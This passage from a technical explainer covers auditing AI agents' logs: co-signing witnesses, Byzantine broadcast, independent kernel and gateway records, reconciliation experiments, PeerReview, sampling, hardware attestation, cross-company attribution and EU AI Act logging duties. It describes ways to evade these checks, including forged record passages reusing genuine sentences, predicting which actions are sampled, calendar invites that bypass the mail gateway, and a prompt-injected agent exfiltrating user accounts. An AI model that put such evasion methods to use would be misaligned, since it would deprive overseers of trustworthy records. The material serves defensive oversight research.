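Another approach is to have outside parties, called witnesses, co-sign each checkpoint before anyone relies on it. A witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only if it receives a valid consistency proof. Suppose the firm's log has four witnesses, at most one of them dishonest, and recipients accept a checkpoint only with three signatures. Two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures from four witnesses, so at least two witnesses would have to sign both. At least one of those two is honest and would refuse. The witnesses handle only hashes,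 so they don't need to read the firm's emails, but they also can't tell whether an event is true.

### Making recipients agree

Byzantine reliable broadcast lets recipients agree on a sender's message without trusting a log operator. The computer scientist Gabriel Bracha devised the best-known protocol in the 1980s. It needs at least 3*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* faulty ones, which may include the sender.

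Suppose there are four participants: agent 7,312's harness, the monitor, the archive and the auditor's server. At most one is faulty, so *f* = 1.

1. The harness sends its event to all the participants.
2. Each participant sends an "echo" of the first version it received to all the others.
3. A participant that has echoes of the same version from three participants, counting its own, sends a "ready" message for that version. It also does this if it has "ready" messages for that version from two participants.
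4. A participant accepts a version once it has "ready" messages for it from three participants, again counting its own.

If the harness sends the supplier's address to the monitor and the outside address to the archive and the auditor, only the monitor and perhaps the harness will echo the supplier's address. This is one echo too few, so nobody accepts it. The archive and the auditor will both echo the outside address. If the harness echoes it too, the protocol can finish, and then all three honest participants, including the monitor, accept the outside address. Otherwise, nobody accepts either address. In both cases, the harness can't get two honest participants to accept different versions.

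Three participants wouldn't be enough to tolerate one faulty participant. The protocol has to work when the faulty participant stays silent, so two echoes would have to be enough. But the faulty participant could then echo one version to the first honest participant and another to the second, and each honest participant would have two matching echoes, but for different versions.

The protocol can't ensure that an event is true. If the harness sends the supplier's address to everyone, they will all accept the false recipient. If it withholds the event, they will accept nothing. The assumption that at most one participant is faulty is also hard to justify if the firm runs the monitor and archive as well as the harness, because one administrator could then control three of the four participants.

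With four participants, each broadcast takes up to 27 messages. Broadcasting each of the firm's 667 events a second would require about 18,000 messages a second, so broadcasting one checkpoint every ten seconds would be more practical. If participants can sign messages, having witnesses co-sign each checkpoint gives much the same protection against conflicting checkpoints with less traffic.

### False identities and floods of events

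Any rule that counts participants fails if one attacker can pose as several of them, as in a Sybil attack. A dishonest operator who secretly ran three of the four witnesses could get any checkpoint signed. Recipients therefore need a fixed list of witnesses that they have good reason to believe are independent.

An attacker can also overload the monitor with spurious events. If the monitor can process 1,000 events a second and normally receives 667, one compromised harness publishing 500 spurious events a second would put it ten minutes behind within an hour. Each of these events could carry a valid signature. The broker can limit the damage by giving each agent an hourly quota. An ordinary agent publishes about 120 events an hour, so even a generous quota of 1,200 would stop this flood almost immediately. The attacker would need about 1,500 registered identities to get around the quota,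 which is a good reason to have a person or a separate system approve each new agent.

Staff have less spare capacity than the monitor. If a security team can investigate 50 alerts a day, chosen at random, and an attacker triggers 950 false ones, a real alert has only about a 5% chance of being investigated that day. Grouping alerts by the agent that caused them would turn 950 alerts from one agent into a single case, but it would help much less if the attacker spread them over 950 agents.

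## Comparing the producer's record with an independent one

If agent 7,312's harness leaves an email out of its events or records the wrong recipient, an auditor can't detect the error from those events alone. The auditor needs a second record of the email from a party that the harness doesn't control. Several programs and organisations handle the email on its way to the supplier, and any of them could record it.

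### Where a second record can come from

| Writer | What it can record about the email | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A proxy between the harness and the model | the tool call the model proposed, and the result the harness reported back | whether the email really went out, and anything the harness did without asking the model |
| The mail gateway | the account, recipient, contents and time of delivery | emails that took another route, and the agent's reasons |
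| An observer in the operating system | the process that opened the connection, and the files it read | the purpose of the action, and anything that happened on other machines |
| The supplier's mail server | the email that arrived | emails to anyone else |
| The model provider | its own copy of each request and reply | the same things as the proxy, plus calls to other providers' models |

The operating system is the hardest of these to avoid on a single machine, because every program needs it to open a file or a network connection. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an observer that uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the operating system's core, the kernel. One set of probes records when the agent starts a program, opens a file or connects to the network. Another reads the traffic between the agent and its model inside the encryption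 library, where the text is unencrypted. To link a model's reply to later actions, the observer checks whether the acting process descends from the agent, whether it acted within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether a file name, address or command from the reply appears in the action.

In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence, and a second language model identified it as an attack. One attack is too few to estimate how often this detection would work, and false alarms were not measured. Monitoring slowed three coding tasks by an average of only 2.9%.

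Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries they observe as "tamper-proof", but that is true only while nobody else controls the kernel. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which presents a later observer of the same type, explicitly assumes that the kernel, the eBPF software and the privileged program that loads the observer are trustworthy. An agent with administrator rights could probably switch the probes off.

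Records at this level can also lack detail. Nian, Yuan and colleagues distinguish an action that a log covers from one that an auditor can reconstruct. If a log shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the returned data, it covers the call, but an auditor can't reconstruct it. An operating system record that shows only an encrypted connection to the mail server has the same weakness.

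A gateway can cover more than email if it holds the agents' credentials. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), every call that needs a credential must pass through a separate component that signs it. The component records the agent, the person whose authority it used, the action, the target and the outcome. Each signed call carries the latest hash of this record, so every service that receives a call holds evidence that can reveal later edits. Local actions, such as editing a file, need no credential, but the harness can report them, and the record labels them as harness reports. An administrator can stop the component, but this also stops its signed heartbeats and leaves a provable gap.

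### Reconciling two records

Reconciliation checks each record against the other. Let *P* be the harness's events for some kind of action over some period, and *W* the independent record of the same actions.

$$W \setminus P = \text{actions with no event from the harness}$$

$$P \setminus W = \text{events with no matching action in the independent record}$$

The events found only in the independent record are those the producer withheld. The events found only in the producer's record are those it invented, along with any real actions the independent writer missed. An event with a false recipient appears in both groups, because its two versions don't match exactly.

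Suppose an agent's harness published 40 external email events in one day and the mail gateway recorded 41 deliveries. Matching events to deliveries by recipient and contents produces 39 pairs, leaving one event and two deliveries. One of those deliveries has the same time and text as the leftover event but a different recipient, so the harness recorded the wrong address. The harness published no event for the other delivery. If the auditor had compared only the totals, the two faults would have looked like one missing event. Looking up each harness event in the gateway's log would have exposed the wrong address but not the omission.

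The independent writer has to observe each field for itself. The gateway needs the real recipient to deliver the email, but it may copy the grant identifier from a header that the harness supplied. If the harness put the same false identifier in that header and in its own record, the two records would match.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes this kind of comparison for agents that run in containers (isolated software environments). Wrappers log the agent's tool requests and shell commands, and a background program watches its files. Another program compares these logs with the agent's own record and scores that record from 0 to 1. The comparison can verify which tools ran, with what inputs and in what order, but not the reasons the agent gave. For the email rule, the firm would also need the list of unmatched entries, because one missing email among thousands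 might hardly change the score.

### What a single record can show

Dai and colleagues measured how much an auditor can learn with and without a second record. They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, most of them for coding. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen kept nothing comparable. A language model made these judgements, citing a file and line for each, and a model from another vendor also found no framework that qualified. Human reviewers checked a sample of the wider audit, but the sample didn't include this property.

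The falsified records mentioned earlier came from 28 runs of the coding harness aider, and aider's own hash chain verified on all of them. In 14 runs, the researchers made aider leave out the model's first reply. In the other 14, they made it add a paragraph claiming that the agent had rerun the tests and that they all passed.

A careful reader might still notice that a record had been altered. To test this, Dai and colleagues took 115 genuine records and made a copy of each with one message removed, changed or added. Three language models and a panel of people then judged the originals and the copies without knowing which were which.

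| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Originals flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but largely because it flagged so many records. If 100 of the firm's 10,000 records were altered, Gemini would, at these rates, flag 85 of them along with about 4,160 unaltered records. Only one in 50 of the records it flagged would be altered, compared with about one in 11 for Sonnet. The researchers had revised their alterations over five rounds to make them hard to spot, so less careful alterations would probably be easier to find.

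The same models correctly identified what had gone wrong in a run in 74% to 91% of cases. A record can therefore be useful for debugging even though its readers can't tell whether it is true. The models also overestimated the share of their evidence that rested on more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

### A second writer outside the harness

Dai and colleagues then added a ledger outside the harness. One part is a proxy that logs every model request and reply. The other logs the processes that start and the files that change, and later versions also log each process's exit code, which shows whether it succeeded. A separate program copies the harness's record as it grows, so later edits to the original are visible.

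To compare the two accounts, a program splits the harness's record into messages, tool calls and tool results. It then reports ledger entries missing from the record (the forward check) and record entries missing from the ledger (the reverse check). Each record format needs its own splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines of code, plus exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself.

The table shows how many alterations the two checks reported when they had only one record at a time, as an auditor would. The last column covers only the reverse check.

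| Test | Added | Changed | Removed | Total | Unaltered records flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five formats, some exemptions written later | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 43 of 44 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three formats, all rules fixed first | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 29 of 30 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more formats, same rules | 21 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 21 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 1 in the first row is too favourable. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these alarms occurred because the harness recorded the last tool result of a run but never sent it back to the model, so the proxy had no copy. The researchers had already exempted such results for one format, and after reading the records they extended the exemption to two others.

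The second row is better evidence because the researchers committed to the rules and exemptions before those runs took place. The rules were also strict enough to raise an alarm. When they compared each of 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, the reverse check flagged all of them.

The forward check reported gaps in 15 of the 84 unaltered records. These gaps were real, because the SWE-agent harness drops some of the model's tool calls. A firm's first findings from such a check will therefore probably be bugs.

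Even with no false alarms in 140 records, the true rate could be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. If each of the firm's 20,000 agents completed five runs a day, there could be up to 2,000 false alarms daily. The firm would have to run the checks on many more of its own records to know how many staff it would need to handle the alarms.

### Attacks on the comparison

Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one false passage to each of 100 records without detection. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 reused a genuine model-written sentence from elsewhere in the run, and all 35 went undetected. The reverse check tested only whether a sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger, so a true report of passing tests could also support a second, false one.

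The repair let each ledger entry match only one entry in the record, except for tool results, which some harnesses store twice. It stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, even though the attacker knew about it, but it raised false alarms for one format from none to 2 in 21. The firm's email comparison needs the same one-to-one matching, or a single delivered reminder could count as evidence for two events.

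False records are harder to detect when the harness gives the model the same false information. The researchers built a harness that changed a failed test result into a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the proxy's log also contained the false result. However, the process that ran the test had returned an exit code for failure, which the ledger had logged. A check on the exit codes detected the false result in all 11 runs where the harness had changed it and raised no alarm on 14 runs without falsification. This is a good reason to keep independent records of both the model's traffic and the actions.

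The exit code shows that a process failed, but not what it printed. One missed alteration changed "failed" to "passed" in a run's final tool result, which never went back to the model. Two others were in a copy of a file that one harness keeps for display, and no rule covered that copy. The reverse check also ignores prompts that a harness writes, so a forger could put false text in them.

The ledger needs about 1.08 times the storage of the records it checks, but the version the researchers ran used 2.78 times their storage because some harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step and the copying program kept every version. If these ratios applied to the firm's 15.1 TB a day of full model inputs, the ledger would add between 16 and 42 TB a day. Delay was much less of a problem, since the proxy added only about a millisecond to a model call.

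The tests covered five harnesses on 14 coding tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes, with a single operator. They are strong evidence that comparing two records works better than reading one. It is still unknown how well the comparison would work for agents that run for days, share memory or send emails.

### Five capture points in HANSARD

Agents that work together can influence one another without calling a tool. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose recording at five points outside the agents' control:

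- calls to a model
- calls to a tool
- messages between agents
- writes to memory
- delegation of a task to another agent

Suppose agent 7,312 reads a false bank account number on a supplier's web page and saves it to shared memory. The next day, another agent pays that account. The tool records contain an ordinary web request and an ordinary payment. A record of the memory write would connect the two.

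The recorder at each point, called a witness, signs and numbers its entries separately for each channel, so a missing number exposes an omission. Before the agents start work, the firm publishes a signed list of the channels it records and the ones it knows it doesn't record. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that the firm never planned to collect from evidence that has disappeared.

Such a list is only as complete as the firm's knowledge of its own systems. OpenAI's agents exchanged their messages through a software package server, which few people would have listed as a message channel beforehand.

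Sardianos and colleagues also consider an adversary who controls some of the recorders. They conclude that no design can defeat this adversary within a single organisation, and that the best available defence is to make the false record conflict with records held elsewhere. They would therefore require an investigator to have support from independent witnesses in separate organisations before naming a responsible party. They call their proposal "an architecture, not a system" and haven't tested it. They also leave open whether recording at all five points would be practical in a busy system.

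### When each party keeps its own log

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built and tested *PeerReview*, a system in which the parties to each message hold evidence about one another. If agent 7,312 orders 500 valves from a supplier's agent and both companies use PeerReview, each company holds evidence about the other's agent.

1. The firm's harness logs the order, then sends it with a signed hash that covers its log up to that entry.
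2. The supplier's harness checks the signature, logs the receipt and replies with a signed hash of its own log.
3. Each side forwards the other's signed hash to the other's witnesses, which are machines assigned to check that party.
4. The witnesses regularly request the party's log and check that it forms a single chain matching every signed hash they hold.
5. They replay the logged inputs through a reference copy of the party's software and compare its outputs with the logged ones.

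If the firm's harness later deletes the order, its log no longer matches the hash that the supplier holds, and the supplier can prove this to anyone. The harness can't avoid this by leaving out the hash, because the supplier would then discard the order. If the harness stops answering requests, the witnesses can only suspect it, since it might be slow.

The full guarantee requires that each group made up of a party and its witnesses include at least one correct machine. Any fault that affects a correct party then eventually leads to either proof against at least one faulty party or lasting suspicion of it. No correct party ever faces a false proof.

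Two dishonest parties can still hide their exchanges with each other. If the supplier's agent agrees to conceal the order and nothing about it affects an honest party, the witnesses receive no evidence. PeerReview also can't check whether reports about the outside world are true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale.

The replay step requires software that always produces the same output from the same input, and language models often don't. The firm could treat each model reply as an input and replay only the harness's code. This would expose a harness that sent an email the model had not requested, but it wouldn't explain why the model replied as it did. *AUDITA* (2026), which adapts PeerReview's protection against false accusations to AI agents, records random seeds and a hash of the model. Sardianos and colleagues caution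 that replay may still be impossible when a provider changes its model without notice.

PeerReview's checks add a lot of computation and network traffic. With two witnesses per machine, a file server's throughput fell to about a third, because each server also had to replay the requests of two others. In an email system with five witnesses per machine, network traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits a second. If up to a tenth of 20,000 machines are faulty, each machine would need about 2,000 witnesses to guarantee that every fault is caught.

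Accepting a small risk reduces this number dramatically. If *φ* is the largest share of faulty machines, *N* the number of machines and *P<sub>f</sub>* the accepted chance that some machine has only faulty witnesses, the number of witnesses each machine needs is

$$\psi = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(1-(1-P_f)^{1/N}\right)}{\ln \varphi} \right\rceil$$

If a tenth of 20,000 machines are faulty, each machine needs seven witnesses to keep the risk that any witness group is entirely faulty to 1% or less. The calculation assumes that the faulty machines are spread at random among the witness groups. One administrator who controlled all the firm's witnesses could make every group faulty at once.

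### Observing only some of the actions

If full independent coverage is too expensive, the firm can observe a random share of actions and look for each one in the harness's record. The earlier formula for sampled logs applies here too. If the independent writer observes each action independently with probability *q*, and the harness withholds the events for *k* actions, the chance of catching at least one is

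$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With 5% coverage and 20 withheld events, this is

$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

| Share of actions observed | 1 event withheld | 20 withheld | 100 withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Partial coverage therefore works well for detecting repeated withholding of events but poorly for detecting a single omission. An attacker who needs only one email to leak a customer list has a 95% chance of avoiding 5% coverage.

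The result also fails if the harness can predict which actions the independent writer will observe. If it can tell every time, it withholds only events for unobserved actions, and the chance of catching it falls to zero. More generally, let *q<sub>i</sub>* be the chance of observing withheld action *i*, given everything the harness knows when it decides. If the selections are independent given that knowledge, the formula becomes

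$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-q_i)$$

Even partial knowledge of which actions are observed makes a harness's omissions much harder to detect. Suppose the harness can recognise nine out of ten observed actions and never mistakes an unobserved one for observed. Only about 0.5% of the actions it classifies as unobserved are in fact observed. If it omits only actions it classifies as unobserved, the chance of catching it after 20 omissions falls from 64% to about 10%.

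A harness could learn which emails are being observed from a fixed schedule, from a published list of high-risk agents, or from timing, if observed emails take a millisecond longer to send. To prevent this, the gateway could keep a short record of every email and let the auditor choose the sample only after the harness's events are final. By then, the harness could no longer use the selection to decide which events to withhold.

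Sampling agents instead of actions weakens the result even if nobody can predict which agents will be chosen. If the firm observes a random 1,000 of its 20,000 agents, it still covers about 5% of actions. But if agent 7,312 sent all 20 unrecorded emails, the firm observes either all of them or none. Its chance of catching at least one is 5%, compared with 64% if it had observed a random 5% of actions.

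### Bypass, collusion and the operator

Comparing two records cannot reveal an action that is missing from both. Zhao and colleagues point out that independent records alone cannot support a claim of compliance, and that the auditor also needs something like a gateway that no action can bypass. In the 84 runs with fixed rules, Dai and colleagues enforced this for their model traffic by placing each harness in a restricted network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no connection got out any other way.

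The firm could similarly configure its network so that only the mail gateway can reach outside mail servers, which would stop agent 7,312 from sending email directly through a shell command. Other routes are easier to overlook. The agent might create a calendar entry and invite the supplier, for example, and the calendar company's server would then send the invitation, with any text the agent had put in it, without going through the firm's gateway. An agent could also hide information in the wording of an approved email. Both records would contain the wording, but not its hidden meaning.

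Even when every action passes through the gateway, the comparison can fail if the same person controls both records or the people who control them collude. An administrator who runs both the harness and the gateway can delete an email from both records, and reconciliation will still find a perfect match. Agreement between the records is therefore reliable only to the extent that the people and systems behind them are separate. Separate teams and passwords help against a compromised harness, but probably not against a senior manager who can instruct both teams.

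Whoever operates the independent record could also alter it. In the Hearsay ledger, the owner of the database could remove its protections and rewrite the ledger. Dai and colleagues therefore obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the runs with fixed rules, and every copy matched the proxy's log exactly. For two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316. The firm can't rely on such copies unless the provider agrees to keep them. The copies also contain only the model's traffic, so the auditor would still need the supplier's records to show which emails arrived.

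### What attested hardware changes

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's administrator can't read or alter. According to *AI Identity* (2026), such hardware supports remote attestation, which gives an outside party cryptographic proof that a machine is running specific, unmodified code. An auditor could review the gateway's published code and then check that the firm's gateway runs it. If the gateway's signing key stays inside the isolated area, an administrator can't use it to sign a false log.

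*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies this to safety checks. A public program surrounds a developer's private agent and handles its inputs, outputs and, where needed, tool calls. With each response, the user receives a signed document that identifies the program's code and contains a hash of the input and response. The user can confirm from this document that the known check ran, and doesn't need to see the agent to do so.

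*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes that each entry in a record of actions refer to a recent attestation of the machine that produced it. If old attestations were accepted, someone could modify the machine and reuse one from before the change. The party relying on the attestation can check that it is recent by choosing a number for it to include.

Attested hardware can also reduce the number of messages the parties must exchange during checking. *TNIC* (2025) does this by rebuilding PeerReview on network cards that attest each message. The design still assumes at least one correct machine among each party and its witnesses.

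The hardware runs whatever code the firm gives it. If a harness's published code doesn't create an event for emails from a second tool, an attested harness will leave those emails out of its record, as an ordinary one would. Attestation also doesn't make the harness's inputs true. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) goes further by attesting whether an agent's observed actions stayed within the limits of its authorised job. This would be more useful to an auditor than proof of which code ran, but it too covers only actions the system observed.

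The firm's gateway is probably a better candidate for attestation than its harness, because it can be a much smaller program, which is easier for an auditor to review. The auditor could then be fairly confident that the log includes every email that passed through the gateway. But if an employee gave an agent access to a private email account from an unrestricted machine, the gateway would still pass its attestation, and its log would have no entries for that account's emails.

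## Keeping and sharing event records across organisations

The firm can put a gateway in front of its own agents, but not a supplier's. Suppose agent 7,312 orders 500 valves. The supplier's agent accepts the order and asks a carrier's agent to deliver them. Only 200 valves arrive, at the wrong warehouse, and each of the three companies insists that its own agent followed instructions.

| Company | Its name for the job | What its records contain | What they lack |
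| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The firm | `PO-4471` | the approval, and the order as sent | what the supplier asked the carrier to do |
| The supplier | `S-90213` | the order as received, and the delivery request | who approved the order, and where the valves went |
| The carrier | `C-77018` | the delivery request, the route and the proof of delivery | the original order |

No company has the whole history. Even an investigator with all three records first has to establish that the three names refer to one job. Reid and colleagues call this a "broken attribution chain". To repair it, they propose a shared identity system that links every agent to a responsible party, a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and a signature from each company on the records of its own agents. The signature commits the company to one account of an action, though it doesn't prove that the action happened. If the firm's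 signed record shows an order for 500 valves and the supplier's shows one for 200, neither company can later change its figure to match.

The companies could also agree that the first agent creates an identifier for the job and every later agent copies it. If they don't, each company can record the adjacent company's identifier for the job next to its own, so that an investigator can follow the job from one company to the next. Under either method, longer chains are more likely to have a missing link. If each handover has a 98% chance of leaving a usable link, a chain of ten handovers is complete only about 82% of the time.

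Even a complete chain of identifiers may not explain why the delivery went to the wrong warehouse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the path along which authority passes from the path along which information passes. The purchasing manager gave authority for the delivery to agent 7,312, which passed it on to the other companies' agents. The address may have come from an old email that the supplier's agent read. An investigator needs both paths, and the information path may lead outside all three companies.

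An agent's authority can also change during a job. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer mistakenly authorises its agent to spend 20,000 dollars, then corrects the limit to 10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The seller's records show an ordinary sale, because the change is recorded only in the buyer's identity system. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents confirm the terms before committing, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period.

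### When a report harms the company that makes it

The company that knows most about a failure often has the most to lose by reporting it. Suppose the supplier's agent sends the firm's confidential prices to a competitor, and only the supplier has a record of the message. Reporting it would cost the supplier *R* in refunds and lost business. If the supplier keeps quiet, there is a probability *d* that someone finds out, and it then pays *R* plus a penalty *F* for concealment. On money alone, reporting is cheaper when

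$$R < d(R+F), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad F > R\,\frac{1-d}{d}$$

If *R* is 200,000 dollars and the chance of discovery, *d*, is 10%, the penalty has to exceed 1.8 million dollars. If *d* is 50%, a penalty above 200,000 dollars is enough. Records held by other parties raise *d*, so they can have the same effect as a much larger penalty.

Heavy fines for the failure itself can backfire because they increase *R*, which makes silence more attractive. A regulator would do better to reserve its harshest penalties for concealment. Companies don't really calculate like this, and few could estimate *d*, but the direction of the incentive seems right.

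Reid and colleagues recommend requiring companies in a shared environment to report incidents to one another. A failure may begin in one company and cause damage in another, and without such reports, a third company with the same weakness would have to discover it for itself.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires both log-keeping and incident reporting. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents. The duties in Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Agent 7,312, which buys valves, probably falls outside both groups, but an agent that ranks job applicants would fall under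 Annex III.

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If the firm buys a recruitment agent from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the firm is the deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | provider, when designing the system | the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
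| 19 | provider | keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | deployer | monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and pass on serious incidents |
| 73 | provider | report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications and support monitoring after the system is on the market. It lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, but not for other uses, such as recruitment agents. The biometric logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

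*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. A job applicant who learns of possible discrimination after seven months might therefore find that the logs have been deleted, although a regulator could argue that recruitment calls for a longer period.

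Suppose the firm discovers that the recruitment agent has rejected nearly every applicant over 50, and that this counts as a serious incident:

1. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the firm must immediately tell the vendor first, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities.
2. The vendor works out whether its system caused the incident. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, it must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident.
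3. The vendor investigates. It may send an incomplete report first, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes without telling the authorities.
4. The authority has to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

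The firm also has to inform the authorities, so the vendor can't suppress an incident that the firm has reported. This protection fails if a report would harm both the firm and the vendor, and here the firm might face claims from the rejected applicants. Each applicant knows of only one rejection, so none can easily detect the pattern.

### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The reason given in the law is slow work on technical standards and on setting up the national bodies that are supposed to check compliance.

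It is less clear when Article 73 starts to apply. Before the amendment, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* gave the date as August 2026. The amendment postpones the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set most of the duties for them, but it doesn't name the chapter that contains Article 73. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting. This reading is sensible because a duty to report on high-risk systems means little before the rules that define them apply, but the amendment doesn't state it explicitly.

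Systems already on the market before these dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment agent sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Vendors often replace the language model inside an agent, and it is unclear whether this would count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

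The amendment also strengthens supervision of some agents. If one company develops both the model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office is usually the sole supervisor. Under the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers of such systems send their incident reports to the AI Office. The Office can order providers to retain data, and it can inspect their premises, copy their records and appoint independent auditors. These powers would help an investigator who already suspects something, but they wouldn't by themselves expose an event that nobody recorded.

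### Who writes the log, and who checks it

None of the four articles requires an independent party to write the log or anyone to compare it with a second record. The vendor can meet Article 12 with a log that its own harness writes. If a programming error omits every action taken through one tool from the log, the authority could argue that the log no longer provides the required traceability, but it would first have to discover the error.

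The phrase "under their control" leaves another gap. If a hosting company holds the logs and neither the vendor nor the firm controls them, Articles 19 and 26 don't clearly require anyone to keep them. The articles also don't provide for shared identifiers, so three companies could each keep good logs but have no way to link their records.

Zhao and colleagues observe that Article 12 requires a system to allow logging but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Omitting such a list from the law is defensible, because a list suited to hiring would not suit a medical device. Technical standards are a more natural place for it.

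Two standards projects address logging by AI systems. The international project, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging, while the European draft prEN 18229-1 also covers transparency and human oversight. The "pr" means that the European bodies have not yet adopted the standard. Once the EU has published a reference to a European standard written for the EU AI Act, a vendor's system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. An international standard has no such effect unless the European bodies adopt it. Zhao and colleagues described guidance on logging as still being drafted in September 2026, and found nothing in the drafts they could read that settles which records are needed to support a given claim.

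The IETF is working on a draft about the identity and authorisation of AI agents, which Zhao and colleagues call AIMS. It builds on OAuth, a widely used system in which a server issues permissions to software. The draft requires audit records to be tamper-evident and to cover at least seven items:

- the agent's authenticated identity
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the resource or tool
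- the requested action and the decision on it
- the time and an identifier that links related records
- any security assessment that influenced the decision
- any later revocation or remedy, with its cause

These items would supply several details that OpenTelemetry's fields don't, in particular who authorised the agent. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the list includes the action and not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. The list, like OpenTelemetry's default record, therefore wouldn't be enough to check the firm's email rule. OWASP, a software security organisation, does ask for such arguments in its guidance.

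The draft is stricter about approval. A click in the agent's own chat window doesn't count as authorisation by itself, and the server has to issue a grant. But the draft leaves each company to write its own policies and decide what counts as compliance. It is an early working-group version and creates no legal duty.

Even good standards may not be enough if vendors implement them differently. Reid and colleagues warn that companies using agent software from Microsoft, Amazon and Google may be unable to share an identity system. No institution is clearly responsible for making the vendors' systems work together.

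### Passing signed events from one company to another

Some companies already exchange security events automatically. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, approved the final version of its standard for these exchanges, the Shared Signals Framework, in September 2025. In a typical use, an identity service warns an application that a user's account has been compromised. A firm could also use the framework to tell suppliers that it has withdrawn an agent's authority.

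The sender is called the transmitter and the recipient the receiver. If the firm is the transmitter and the supplier is the receiver, the exchange works like this:

1. The supplier's software reads a configuration file that the firm publishes. It contains the addresses to contact and the location of the public keys for checking signatures.
2. The supplier asks the firm to create a stream. It lists the kinds of event it wants and chooses push or poll delivery. The firm replies with the kinds it will actually deliver, which may be fewer.
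3. When the firm revokes agent 7,312's session, its software creates a security event token. This is a signed record with a unique identifier, the sender, the intended recipient, the time of issue and the event itself.
4. With push delivery, the firm sends the token to the supplier's server, which checks it and replies that it has accepted it. With polling, the supplier asks for waiting tokens and acknowledges them by listing their identifiers in a later request.
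5. If no acknowledgement arrives, the firm can send the token again. The supplier recognises a duplicate by its identifier.

Push is usually faster, but the supplier has to run a server that the firm can reach. With polling, the supplier can stay behind a firewall. In both cases, the acknowledgement shows that the supplier accepted the token, but it doesn't show whether the supplier stopped taking orders from agent 7,312.

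The supplier can test the stream by asking the firm to send a verification event. Receiving the event shows that the connection works, but not that the firm has sent everything it should. The tokens don't have to carry consecutive numbers, so a withheld event leaves no gap. RFC 8417, which defines the tokens, describes their contents as statements from the issuer's perspective. The framework therefore protects an honest sender against impersonation and lost messages, but relies on the sender to report promptly and truthfully.

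This assumption is fair when both sides want the message to arrive. The firm has good reason to report a stolen credential before someone uses it to order valves, but much less reason to send an event showing that its own agent leaked the supplier's prices. Companies would also have to agree on new event types for purchases, approvals and other agent actions, because the standard types concern accounts, sessions and credentials.

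### Compulsory reporting in the US stock market

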